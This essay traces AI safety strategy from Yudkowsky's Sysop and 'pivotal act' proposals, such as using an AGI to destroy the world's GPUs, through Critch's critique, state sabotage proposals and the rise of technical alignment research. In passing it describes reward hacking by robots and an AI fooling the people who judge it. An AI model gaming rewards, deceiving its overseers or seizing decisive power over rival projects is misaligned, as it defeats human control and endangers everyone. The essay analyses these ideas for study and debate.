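Yudkowsky arrived at the Sysop by criticizing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are minds running on computers and live in separate communities, called polises, that leave each other in peace. He did not see why the peace would last. If each new superhuman AI founded a polis with its own definition of Friendliness, most of these AIs might be good, but eventually one would be an aggressor and would swallow everybody who lacked impregnable defences. If impregnable defences did exist, the rulers of a closed polis could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody could break in to stop them. He thought a single Sysop would prevent both the conquest and the torture.

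The Sysop was Yudkowsky's guess about what a Friendly AI would decide, and he wrote that the AI's programmers would not get to choose. If someone showed that neither problem existed, or that a Sysop would not help, he would lose his reason for expecting one. He also treated the objection that no single entity can be trusted with so much power as a factual claim for the AI to assess. He thought that power corrupts humans because of how they evolved, and that it need not corrupt minds in general.

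This leaves everyone else with little say, because programmers who switch on an AI they expect to take charge of the solar system have already decided something for the whole species, even if the AI makes the final choice. Yudkowsky also didn't want the public to know at the time. If a project was in the middle of a hard takeoff, he wanted it to call the institute's expert on Friendliness, and the expert to tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky. He feared a worldwide panic unless society had changed a great deal by then.

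### Dealing until the ace comes up

Yudkowsky's article *Pivotal act* compares the arrival of one AI after another to flipping through a deck of cards, where the ace of spades turns up sooner or later. It appeared on Arbital, a website where he published explanations of alignment in the mid-2010s. Red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. People keep dealing until they reach an ace or a card that stops the game, and the other cards are AIs that settle nothing. Even if customers want voice assistants and not general AIs, selling them assistants doesn't prevent anyone from building a general AI later.

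Suppose, with an invented figure, that the chance of catastrophe is 2% every year. The chance of getting through a century is 0.98 multiplied by itself a hundred times, so the chance of a catastrophe is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

| Yearly risk | Risk over a century | Years until the total risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, constant | 39% | 138 |
| 1%, constant | 63% | 69 |
| 2%, constant | 87% | 34 |
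| 5%, constant | 99% | 14 |
| 2%, then falling by a twentieth each year | 33% | never |

If AI poses a constant risk of disaster over time, halving that risk only postpones the disaster. This is the reasoning behind both the Sysop and the pivotal act, each of which was meant to end the risk altogether.

The totals depend heavily on the yearly risk staying constant, as the last row shows. If the risk starts at 2% and shrinks by a twentieth of its value each year, the total never exceeds about 33%, however many years pass. Better computer security, a treaty and a growing understanding of AI could together produce such a decline without any decisive event. People also learn from near misses, which the shuffled deck leaves out. And a black ace ends the game only if existing defenses can't beat it. In 2001 Yudkowsky himself thought that the contest between offensive and defensive technology could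 go either way. On the other hand, the yearly risk may rise as computers improve and more people become able to build a dangerous AI, in which case the table understates the total risk.

A pivotal act carries its own risk. If the yearly risk of extinction without one is 2%, an act with a 50% chance of killing everyone is as dangerous as 34 years of doing nothing. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 50% would find the same act worthwhile if it removed that risk for more than a year. Much of the later disagreement over pivotal acts was about the size of that yearly risk.

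### What counted as pivotal

Yudkowsky defined pivotal acts as actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". In one of his examples, an AI can build machines out of molecules, and its operators use it to scan fifty researchers and run copies of their minds 10,000 times faster than a human brain. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, so this wouldn't save the world by itself, but he counted it as pivotal because each copy would get 27 years of thinking time for every day their competitors had. He also counted making the best humans far more intelligent than anyone alive now, by any method, and preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, preferably for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage.

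Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not be pivotal, because none of these would change the danger from AI. He considered a unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies a borderline case. An effective compute cap would presumably be one too, so there is no sharp line between pivotal acts and slower political measures.

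He called the term "guarded", meaning that people should refuse to stretch it. To illustrate the temptation, he described a funder worried about extinction who offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher who applies with a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robotic vehicles. The researcher argues that unemployment might slow the economy, which might make countries more hostile, which might make an arms race harder to prevent. Yudkowsky did not deny that such an effect could exist, but he objected that the paper would be one small contribution among thousands to something like world peace, while the fifty fast researchers would be the only ones of their kind.

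He was equally strict about ideas he found more interesting. One was an AI confined so thoroughly that it could only report whether a theorem chosen in advance had a valid proof, with the proof itself thrown away. Such a machine might be safe and would help mathematics, but he knew of no theorem that would save the world if it were known to be true. He wrote that MIRI would make the machine a high priority if a reader thought of such a theorem.

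Under this strict definition, a researcher who looks only for pivotal acts will pass over small improvements that add up to a large one. In the card game, a card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Forty cards of the second kind would together raise the chance from 50% to 90%.

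Originally, "pivotal" events included disasters, such as an AI destroying humanity. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues found this confusing because destroying the world is the easiest way to change it permanently, so anyone who asked how hard pivotal acts were could get very different answers depending on whether disasters counted. On 16 November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, the colleague restricted the definition to good events. By 2022, people were already using the term more loosely, for anything that would delay AGI by a few years. A delay alone does not meet the stricter definition, because somebody also needs a way to turn the extra years into a lasting solution.

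### Why one task looked easier than everything

The Sysop would always have had to know what was good for everybody. MIRI later had a similar long-term goal, which was an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on the answer. Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition. A mistake in specifying it could be irreversible, and the first team to build AGI might have only months to get it right before a rival appeared.

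An AI built for one large task would not have to understand human values in full. It could make the world safe for a while, and people could then take decades over the harder problem. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a post that set out MIRI's view, gives an engineering reason for limiting the AI, which is that every extra capability is something else to align and another thing that can fail. MIRI advised developers to keep the system's abilities to a minimum in addition to making it as safe as possible, and to design it to fail safely even if it turned out much smarter than planned. Some readers had misread the case for limited abilities as permission to cut corners on safety as long as the system stayed weak.

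The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave a reason in 2022 to doubt that the task would be easier. She argued that what a given agent wants is a natural concept that might have a short mathematical definition, whereas "without undesirable side effects" is much more complex than it looks. Even an AI that only has to put a strawberry on a plate must know which side effects people would mind. Yudkowsky replied that learning human preferences was much harder, because people would have to train the AI while it was at a safe level of intelligence, then rely on what it had learned once it reached a dangerous level and could fool the people judging it. Neither had built either kind of system, and the question is still open.

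A reader of *Two clarifications* noticed that MIRI had once aimed to build an AI that would act for humanity from the start, but now wanted to build a limited one first. The reader complained that MIRI had never properly explained the change. The complaint is fair, and the change was the most important revision of the Sysop idea. It also made the proposal more modest, because the limited AI would do one job and leave the future to people.

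### MIRI's target and MIRI's plan

In December 2017 MIRI published its view of how a good outcome was most likely to come about, reasoning backwards from that outcome in eight steps (MIRI 2017). Humanity would eventually choose a good long-term future, but it would first need a stable period in which to choose without haste. To get one, somebody had to end the "acute risk period", during which anyone who works out how to build AGI might destroy the world with it. That would take some new technology, most likely from an AGI that could safely automate a small set of scientific and engineering tasks. The AGI should have as few abilities as those tasks required. Its builders would need a lead over their rivals and a detailed understanding of their own system. They would have that understanding only if researchers had steered towards understandable designs early on.

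This describes a pivotal act without using the term. MIRI called it the "mainline" route to success, and added that other routes were less likely but still deserved some of the world's effort. According to *Two clarifications*, the list was a forecast of how things would go if they went well, but at least two readers mistook it for "MIRI's organizational plan". MIRI was not trying to build an AGI, and was working only on the eighth step, the early choice of understandable designs.

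MIRI's researchers used the pivotal act as a planning target, much as an engineer might design a bridge to carry a forty-tonne lorry without owning such a lorry. It set how capable an AI they had to learn to align, and ruled out methods that would work only on weak systems. An operational plan would name a team, a machine, a target and a date, and would need funding. MIRI spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and hoped to hire around ten researchers over the next two years. That would pay for mathematics and some programming, but was far too little to build AGI before Google.

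A year later MIRI stopped publishing most of its work, and this is the hardest piece of evidence to interpret. Nate Soares, then the executive director, announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018) that results would stay inside the institute unless the staff specifically decided to release them. He said MIRI was in a hurry and could work faster without having to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. He also worried that insights about alignment might help people build more powerful AI.

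Soares used two comparisons to show why he could not be sure whether an insight was safe to publish. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more reliable by keeping track of rounding errors, but it will never speed up AI development, so publishing an insight of that kind is harmless. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to develop programs that can. Nobody can tell in advance which kind a new insight will be. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas for this reason, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside.

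MIRI's secrecy is weak evidence either way, because a group with a secret plan to use AI on the world would keep its research private, and so would a group afraid of speeding up AI progress. Two details might raise suspicion of such a plan. A footnote describes the new research as being about aligning AGIs that perform limited tasks, which is what the steps of 2017 called for. Soares also imagined sharing the work early with a project that had good security and a commitment to the common good, if one approached MIRI. But a group about to build an AGI would not wait for another project to approach it, and Soares wrote that MIRI's new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures "anytime soon". He expected the policy to make it harder to hire, collaborate and raise money, and MIRI accepted those drawbacks. In a discussion of MIRI (2025), the institute's fundraiser seven years later, an employee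 still gave the fear of speeding up progress as the reason for the policy.

MIRI did hold back some of its thinking on strategy. A reader who asked for more detail about the eight steps was told that some of the topics were "reasonably sensitive" and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing.

### A project nobody founded

One of the unpublished documents, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), came out on 30 May 2022. Yudkowsky had written it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who wanted to know what a good AGI project would look like. He had been complaining that "there is no good guy group in AGI", and that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join.

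His requirements were that everyone in command, including the whole board, had to understand how dangerous and difficult alignment is, and the technical leaders had to be free to prepare to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI. Everyone on the project had to agree to secrecy. The AI would run on machines cut off from the internet, in a room with guards who had security clearance, and stealing the code should take even a major government an unusual effort. The project needed a lead of about two years over everyone else. It should aim for the weakest AGI, doing the least dangerous thinking, that could stop the next project from destroying the world.

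Yudkowsky also considered what would happen after a pivotal act, which most discussions leave out. In his view, the first limited AGI could not defend the world against a real superintelligence, and its operators would barely be able to run it safely, so they could not allow independent AGI projects to go ahead under light supervision. Whoever commanded the first AGI could therefore veto anything that anyone else wanted to do with AGI, from advanced science to copying human minds. If the commanders had bad values, he wrote, humanity could permanently lose almost everything worth having. This was the central political problem with pivotal acts, which the AI Nanny proposal also raised, and his answer was to choose the commanders very carefully.

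That answer is weak because outsiders could not check the choice. A government deciding whether to leave such a project alone would have had to rely on Yudkowsky's judgment. He thought the technical leadership would essentially have to go through him or Soares, though he did not rule out the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. He had no instructions that others could follow to learn the right way of thinking, and he called this the worst difficulty of all.

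*Six Dimensions* is the closest published document to an operational plan, but Yudkowsky judged that no project met the requirements. He considered DeepMind the obvious candidate in terms of resources, and wrote that if he had "a ton of money" he might build a new organisation out of OpenAI researchers who passed his screening. He advised against attempting a single global project like the Manhattan Project, because people would fail to put it in trustworthy hands and would only create a more dangerous competitor. The document contains no budget and does not describe what the AGI would do to stop other projects.

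### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was destroying the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He used it in conversations with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. MIRI published the conversations in November 2021, the day before the change to the definition. Yudkowsky expected that only a few groups would have AGI for between a few months and two years, and thought one of them would have to use it to protect the world before the others caught up. Ngo asked whether an AI might be safer if it only worked out plans for a hypothetical goal and had no wish to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought most of the danger lay in the search for a plan, because anything able to find one that changes the world would already be thinking in a dangerous way, whoever carried it out.

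Yudkowsky (2022) gave the argument its best-known form that June in *AGI Ruin*. As in 2001, he argued that a halt by all the powerful actors would only gain time, because weaker ones would eventually be able to build AGI unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He also argued that a careful group could not solve the problem by building something weak and harmless, because a system as safe as a sponge would not stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later.

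The careful group therefore has to do something large. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not advocate burning all GPUs, because it would mean sending microscopic machines all over the planet to find them, which is needlessly hard to align. He called it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that a real pivotal act would need. He could use the example to test a proposed alignment method by asking how it would work on a system able to shut down every GPU in the world, and many clever proposals failed immediately. He added that every pivotal act he knew of was too far outside normal politics to discuss, and that he expected this to remain so.

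He also denied that there is a "weak" pivotal act, one that an AI could perform while being too weak to hurt anyone. If the task were that easy, people could do it today without the AI. An AGI strong enough for the task would, like a nuclear reactor, be safe only while its safety systems kept working. This undermines much of the earlier hope that limiting an AI to one task would make alignment manageable, because even the smallest useful task now required an AI that could kill everyone. He lowered his standard for success accordingly, and would accept a pivotal AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. On the invented 2% a year, that would be a terrible choice. It makes sense only for someone who thinks extinction within a few years is nearly certain.

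In the discussion after the Ngo conversations, Yudkowsky compared melting GPUs with "the least difficult pivotal act I can currently see", so he had another act in mind, but he did not say what it was. The same exchange is the best evidence that nobody at MIRI was preparing to carry it out. A reader asked whether the team would have a government behind it, since otherwise the nearest authority would surely arrest everyone and seize the AI. Yudkowsky replied that even with alignment solved, he did not see how anyone would realistically get into a position to act. The least implausible possibilities he could offer were that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would form a secret team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. The reader doubted that Singapore could keep the AI from larger powers.

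The GPU example has practical problems that probably also apply to the unnamed act. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and chip designers would study the tiny machines and disguise their products. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* pointed out that every government would then see the team as an enemy, and that countries would rebuild their factories in a more hostile world. To make the result last, the AI would have to defeat the world's armed forces, and the team would have to become a government or take one over. The commenter doubted that an AI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than a fully Friendly one. A defender agreed that melting the GPUs once would not be enough, and suggested machines that were very hard to eradicate, or AI-written propaganda that would not provoke governments. The defender offered these only to show the range of possibilities,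 not as serious plans.

By the four grades, Yudkowsky and MIRI analysed pivotal acts at length, recommended that somebody competent eventually perform one, and organised research that would have made one safer. No public document shows them, or anyone else, organising to perform one.

### Critch's objection

By 2022, some people nevertheless saw a pivotal act as something to carry out, not only as an engineering target. In April of that year, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, wrote in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch 2022) that he had heard dozens of people argue that the first group with a safe AGI should shut down all the others by force. Many were joking or left it unclear whether they were, but at least a dozen were serious when he pressed them. He wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share the view. This is one man's report of private conversations,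 but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

Critch agreed with them that AGI could cause extinction and that the world must not let unsafe projects continue. He even thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse devices that wreck electronics without an explosion. But he did not think the AGI developers should be the ones planning to use them. He argued that a company would probably develop other surprising abilities before it reached AGI. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who could then help with regulation, so the company would not have to do everything alone at the last minute.

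He also thought that planning a pivotal act would do harm years before anyone carried it out. Employees change jobs, so rival companies would learn that the group was willing to destroy their property. They would fear for their businesses and perhaps their lives, and hurry to build AGI first. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this counts as greater enmity, which leads every team to take less care. The group would have to recruit people who were comfortable attacking others for the greater good, and its chief executive might wonder whether one of them would leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against the company. If the group built a powerful system, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly.

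Yudkowsky replied scornfully that Critch's plan for emergency powers was "obviously impossible in real life" and suggested that Critch start with the simpler task of getting governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, used the same example. He argued that governments had not banned this research even though everybody understands what a plague is and no huge industry profits from creating one, and he asked why a demonstration of AI would do better. Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with those of getting every major government to act. He thought acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, but gave no calculation.

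About a year later Wentworth conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to restraining AI, which counted somewhat against his view. Critch's prediction about fear is harder to test. One commenter doubted that intentions to carry out a pivotal act mattered much to the race, because companies already had plenty of reasons to hurry. Competition has grown fiercer since 2022 without any leading company announcing a pivotal act, which suggests that the commenter was right about the cause of the race. But an announced plan to destroy competitors' computers might still have done harm.

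A more useful suggestion in the same discussion, and one Critch liked, was that the two sides were trading technical ability against political ability. Someone who could build a perfectly obedient superintelligence in a basement would need no allies, and a ruler whom the whole world obeyed would need no AI. Any realistic effort has limited amounts of both abilities, so a group with less of one needs more of the other.

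### Acts, processes and small steps

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch distinguished a result from the way it is reached. His example was an "AI immune system", made up of a far more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if companies designed the emitters and various states installed them on their own territory. He thought a process was safer, because no single step would change the whole world, and easier, because the people involved would not keep alarming others.

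Yudkowsky said he chose the example of burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", and that Critch's version sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how the operators would monitor every computer on Earth, and what they would do to a country that refused. Other commenters added that a system for spotting rogue AIs among all the world's computers would have to be large, complicated and frequently updated, and that a superhuman hacker could probably break into it. They also noted that if the system falsely detected a rogue AI in China, an American emitter would have to attack Chinese territory.

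The dispute was also about what "safer" meant. In a reply to Critch, a commenter who thought a pivotal act was probably necessary distinguished a project that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by one. For example, when American regulators blocked new tests for COVID-19 early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from faulty tests, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a careful AGI project that waits for many institutions to agree may be blameless and still lose to a careless one. The commenter also objected to making the topic shameful, because if humanity turns out to need a pivotal act, it would be better for people to have spent years debating it than to improvise one in the last few weeks.

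Jan Kulveit, who studies complex systems and AI alignment, rejected the concept. He accepted that the present course ends in catastrophe if nobody changes it, but thought that many small, gradual changes could lead to a good outcome. The definition of a pivotal act excludes this kind of change. A programme that persuaded some developers each year to take safety seriously would not count, even if many such programmes together would be enough. He compared AI with a nuclear power station. A squad of soldiers could in theory have prevented the Chernobyl accident by storming the control room, but engineers make reactors safe mostly by adding layers of protection at many points. He also invited readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. He guessed that deliberate pivotal acts had about a 2% to 5% chance of being the solution.

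The reply was that AGI is new, and that general observations about complex systems barely apply to it. On this view, only certain solutions would make AGI safe, and many small measures would achieve nothing. Which view is right depends on how AI's abilities grow. If they rise gradually and the first failures are small enough to survive, layers of protection can accumulate and the yearly risk can fall, as it does in the last row of the table. If one system suddenly becomes able to overpower everyone, the layers are useless unless they were already enough. AI has progressed very fast since 2022, but in many steps and across several companies, with none far ahead of the others. That fits Kulveit's view better than Yudkowsky's, though it can't rule out a later jump.

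### Revisions since 2025

After GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some writers returned to the possibility that a new method might produce a sudden takeoff. A campaigner who works to warn the public about AI argued that the GPU example had always obscured the need to suppress humanity indefinitely, since people would want to rebuild their chips, and that how to melt the chips was a minor technical question by comparison. The campaigner proposed a "gentle foom", in which an obedient and harmless superintelligent AI demonstrates what it could do, explains the danger, and switches itself off. People would then choose freely whether to regulate.

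This removes the tyranny but brings back the weakness that Yudkowsky and Wentworth saw in Critch's plan. Once the AI is off, the plan depends on governments acting before the next project succeeds. The builders would also have to solve alignment first, under the same time pressure. It is still an improvement in that a team that overestimated the danger would have destroyed nothing.

Other proposals also relied on force, but had governments use it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a state that saw a rival closing in on superintelligence could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. The threat alone might deter everyone from trying. This approach does not require an AGI, so nobody has to align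 one beforehand. But states would have to judge correctly how close a rival was, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers.

MIRI moved in the same direction after announcing its turn to policy and public outreach (MIRI, 2024). The treaty its staff drafted in 2025 also rests on the belief that someone must stop the development of dangerous AI, but it gives that job to a coalition of governments. This arrangement is close to the borderline case Yudkowsky had described on Arbital years before.

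## How did technical alignment research become the field's main work?

MIRI's staff drafted a treaty against superintelligence in 2025, but the institute's founders had wanted to build a superintelligence themselves. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice from about spring 2001, Yudkowsky gave the institute's long-term purpose as "designing, developing, and teaching" the program that would become the first AI to surpass people.

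The institute preferred technical work from the beginning, so the common account, in which the field moved from drastic measures to technical research, is wrong about the starting point. But the purpose of that work changed. From 2013 the institute concentrated on the mathematics that a Friendly AI would need. Soon afterwards a newer group of researchers set out to make other people's AI systems safe.

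MIRI has since written that its goal in 2000 was to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. MIRI says it turned to alignment in about 2003. That seems a little late, since *Creating Friendly AI* came out in 2001, but Yudkowsky may have taken longer to fully give up the assumption.

In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues called Friendly AI the institute's "primary approach", partly because they thought a restrictive treaty would be too hard to enforce. When MIRI turned to policy in 2023, it said that treaties had come to look more achievable and technical work less promising. Either change would have been a reason to switch under the 2010 reasoning.

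### A charity evaluator's objections

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, kept receiving requests to evaluate the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He thought the institute's own plan might make a catastrophe more likely.

He imagined that the institute had written a formal argument that its AI was Friendly and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the AI on, arguing that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where experts have published proofs of security for decades and still find that some are wrong or prove the wrong thing.

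Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI", which would work like Google Maps. The program works out which route scores best and shows it to the user, who can ignore it. An agent would also carry out the result. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent and could even help people solve the problem of Friendliness. Others told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that developers that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This was an argument for restriction, but he did not say what the measures would be.

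The people who expected agents were right. Companies first sold chatbots that only answered questions, then let them act, because customers pay for finished tasks. Karnofsky was right about the value of experiments, which now make up most safety research. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, generally accepted that either the complaints were correct or the institute had not answered them clearly in writing.

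### From building an AI to proving theorems

In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI 2013). Oxford and Cambridge had begun outreach with more prestige than MIRI could offer. Mathematics was also easier to share, because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without believing that AI is dangerous. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft within hours. A workshop cost only about $5,000.

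One of these problems was the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI will replace itself with a new version only after proving that anything the new version proves safe really is safe. The logician Martin Löb proved that an ordinary formal system can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true" only if it can already prove *P*. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. The AI could trust only successors that reason with a weaker system than its own, so its reasoning system would get weaker with each rewrite. Workarounds exist for simplified cases, but nobody has built an advanced AI that works by proving things about its successors.

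According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute published roughly as much research on Friendly AI that year as in all earlier years combined. This means it had published very little on its main subject before 2013.

MIRI had not given up on building AI. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a debate that October between Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on one side and Karnofsky and two machine-learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, on the other. Yudkowsky thought civilisation was not dealing with Friendliness, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope that handing safety results to a careless project thirty years later would work. He did not think MIRI had to build the AI itself, but he thought whoever did would have to care about safety from the first line of code.

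Steinhardt wanted to rely more on statistical testing and less on proof. Yudkowsky objected, much as he had to Hibbard's rule, that an AI wanting people to smile could pass ten thousand tests and still start manufacturing smiling faces once it was powerful enough. Amodei thought an AI that understood people so well but had such a crude goal would be very strangely built. He also suspected that many dangerous AIs would first make obvious mistakes about the world, which would stop them from doing much harm. Yudkowsky answered that experience corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad values. If he was right, experiments on weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones, and most of the safety research that followed has limited value.

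By mid-2014 AI researchers were asking what they and their students could work on. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) set a $1.7 million fundraising goal and described MIRI as the only place offering full-time jobs in Friendly AI research.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute gathered about 80 AI researchers, executives, economists and lawyers in San Juan in early January 2015. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes a session on the intelligence explosion, with Bostrom and Elon Musk among the speakers and Yudkowsky on the panel, and another on laws to protect the AI industry and consumers. None of the announced sessions was about slowing AI down, although the meeting's rules kept what people said private.

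The open letter followed on 11 January. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists more than 70 researchers among the first signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now has 11,251 signatures. Yudkowsky and Hibbard both signed, as did the founders of DeepMind and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. People with such different views could sign because the letter recommended only more research on making AI reliable and beneficial.

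Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, drafted the agenda that went with the letter. They divided the technical work into four parts:

- verification, which means proving that a system meets its formal requirements
- validity, which means making sure those requirements don't lead to unwanted behaviour
- security against manipulation by outsiders
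- control, which means letting people correct a system that is already running

A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible illustrates the problem of validity, because it can meet the requirement perfectly by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The agenda also listed policy as a subject for study, and its suggested criteria for judging policies included enforceability and the danger of stifling useful technology.

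In the summer of 2015, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this one calling for a worldwide ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it that year (Conn, 2015). Many AI researchers would support banning a particular use of AI, but nobody had asked them to stop their own research.

At the end of the conference, Musk promised $10 million for research grants, and CSER (2015) reported that most of it would go to technical work. Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July the institute announced grants to 37 of them totaling $7 million, part of which came from Open Philanthropy. The average grant was about $190,000, and the total was four times what MIRI had hoped to raise in all of 2014.

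### Five problems and a cleaning robot

A year later Amodei and Steinhardt, who had both argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gave machine-learning researchers a list of problems to work on. They and their co-authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour, and illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

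| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because its owner is too busy to check every item |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

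The vase example shows why these problems are hard. A programmer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else the robot should leave alone. The programmer could instead penalise any difference between the room's present and original states, but the robot would then try to prevent all change, including changes made by people. It is better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still can also do damage if the robot is carrying something heavy.

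Another idea is to penalise a robot's influence, measured by how much information its possible actions carry about what happens next. But a robot that can only choose whether to press one button has at most one bit of influence by this measure, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million homes.

Amodei and colleagues thought that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. This approach made the subject respectable enough that a student could publish on reward hacking at an ordinary conference without taking a position on human extinction. But it depended on problems in today's systems resembling those in far more capable ones, an assumption Yudkowsky had disputed in 2013.

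### Money, company teams and staff numbers

Open Philanthropy became the largest funder of this work. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had helped draft the 2015 agenda. In March 2017 it granted OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, $30 million over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board because he wanted influence over how a leading developer handled safety. Later that year Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

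By then both OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams, and in June 2017 they published a method together. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

so a clip that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The first program then practises to raise its score. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is difficult to define in code. Companies later used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into assistants.

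Company teams depended on their employers' priorities. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left.

In 2022 about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 100 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 there were about 620 in technical work and 490 in non-technical work. The number of technical researchers had doubled, but their share of the total had fallen from three quarters to just over half. The table gives rough numbers for some of the larger groups in 2025 and for the kind of mathematics that MIRI took up in 2013.

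| Kind of work | People in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Governance | 220 |
| Interpretability (working out how a trained model produces its output) | 120 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 80 |
| Advocacy | 80 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of ideal agents) | 8 |

These counts cover organisations known for AI safety, so they miss many academics. They count one organisation twice, and they put each technical organisation under a single heading, which places all of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability. Even allowing for a large error in the last row, very few people still worked on the kind of problem that MIRI had considered most urgent.

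Spending is harder to measure. One estimate from early 2025 put spending on AI safety at about $100 million a year and on developing more capable AI at about $200 billion, two thousand times as much. The first figure probably leaves out much of what companies spend on their own safety teams.

### What remained of restriction

Interest in restriction continued between 2015 and 2021 but became milder or more theoretical. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, and published 23 principles that at least 90% of those present had accepted. Under these principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and AI that improves or copies itself should be under strict controls. The last principle repeated Bostrom's common good principle almost word for word. The principles were recommendations, the third of the four grades,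 and included no limit that a company could break and no call for a halt.

OpenAI made a more specific promise in its April 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is a conditional pause by one company, and it also counts as recommended. In the simplest race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, with full enmity, one of five competitors dropping out raises each remaining team's safety level only from 20% to 25%. The promise would have done much more good if every company had made it. OpenAI would also have decided for itself whether a rival was careful enough.

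Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at FHI, published a research agenda for AI governance in August 2018. He divided the field into the technical landscape, the politics of AI and the design of ideal institutions, and asked how states might avoid a race and verify an agreement. He analysed restrictions without recommending one, but his programme hired staff and grew into a centre with about 40 people by 2025. Governance research reached the fourth grade, organised work, years before any particular restriction did.

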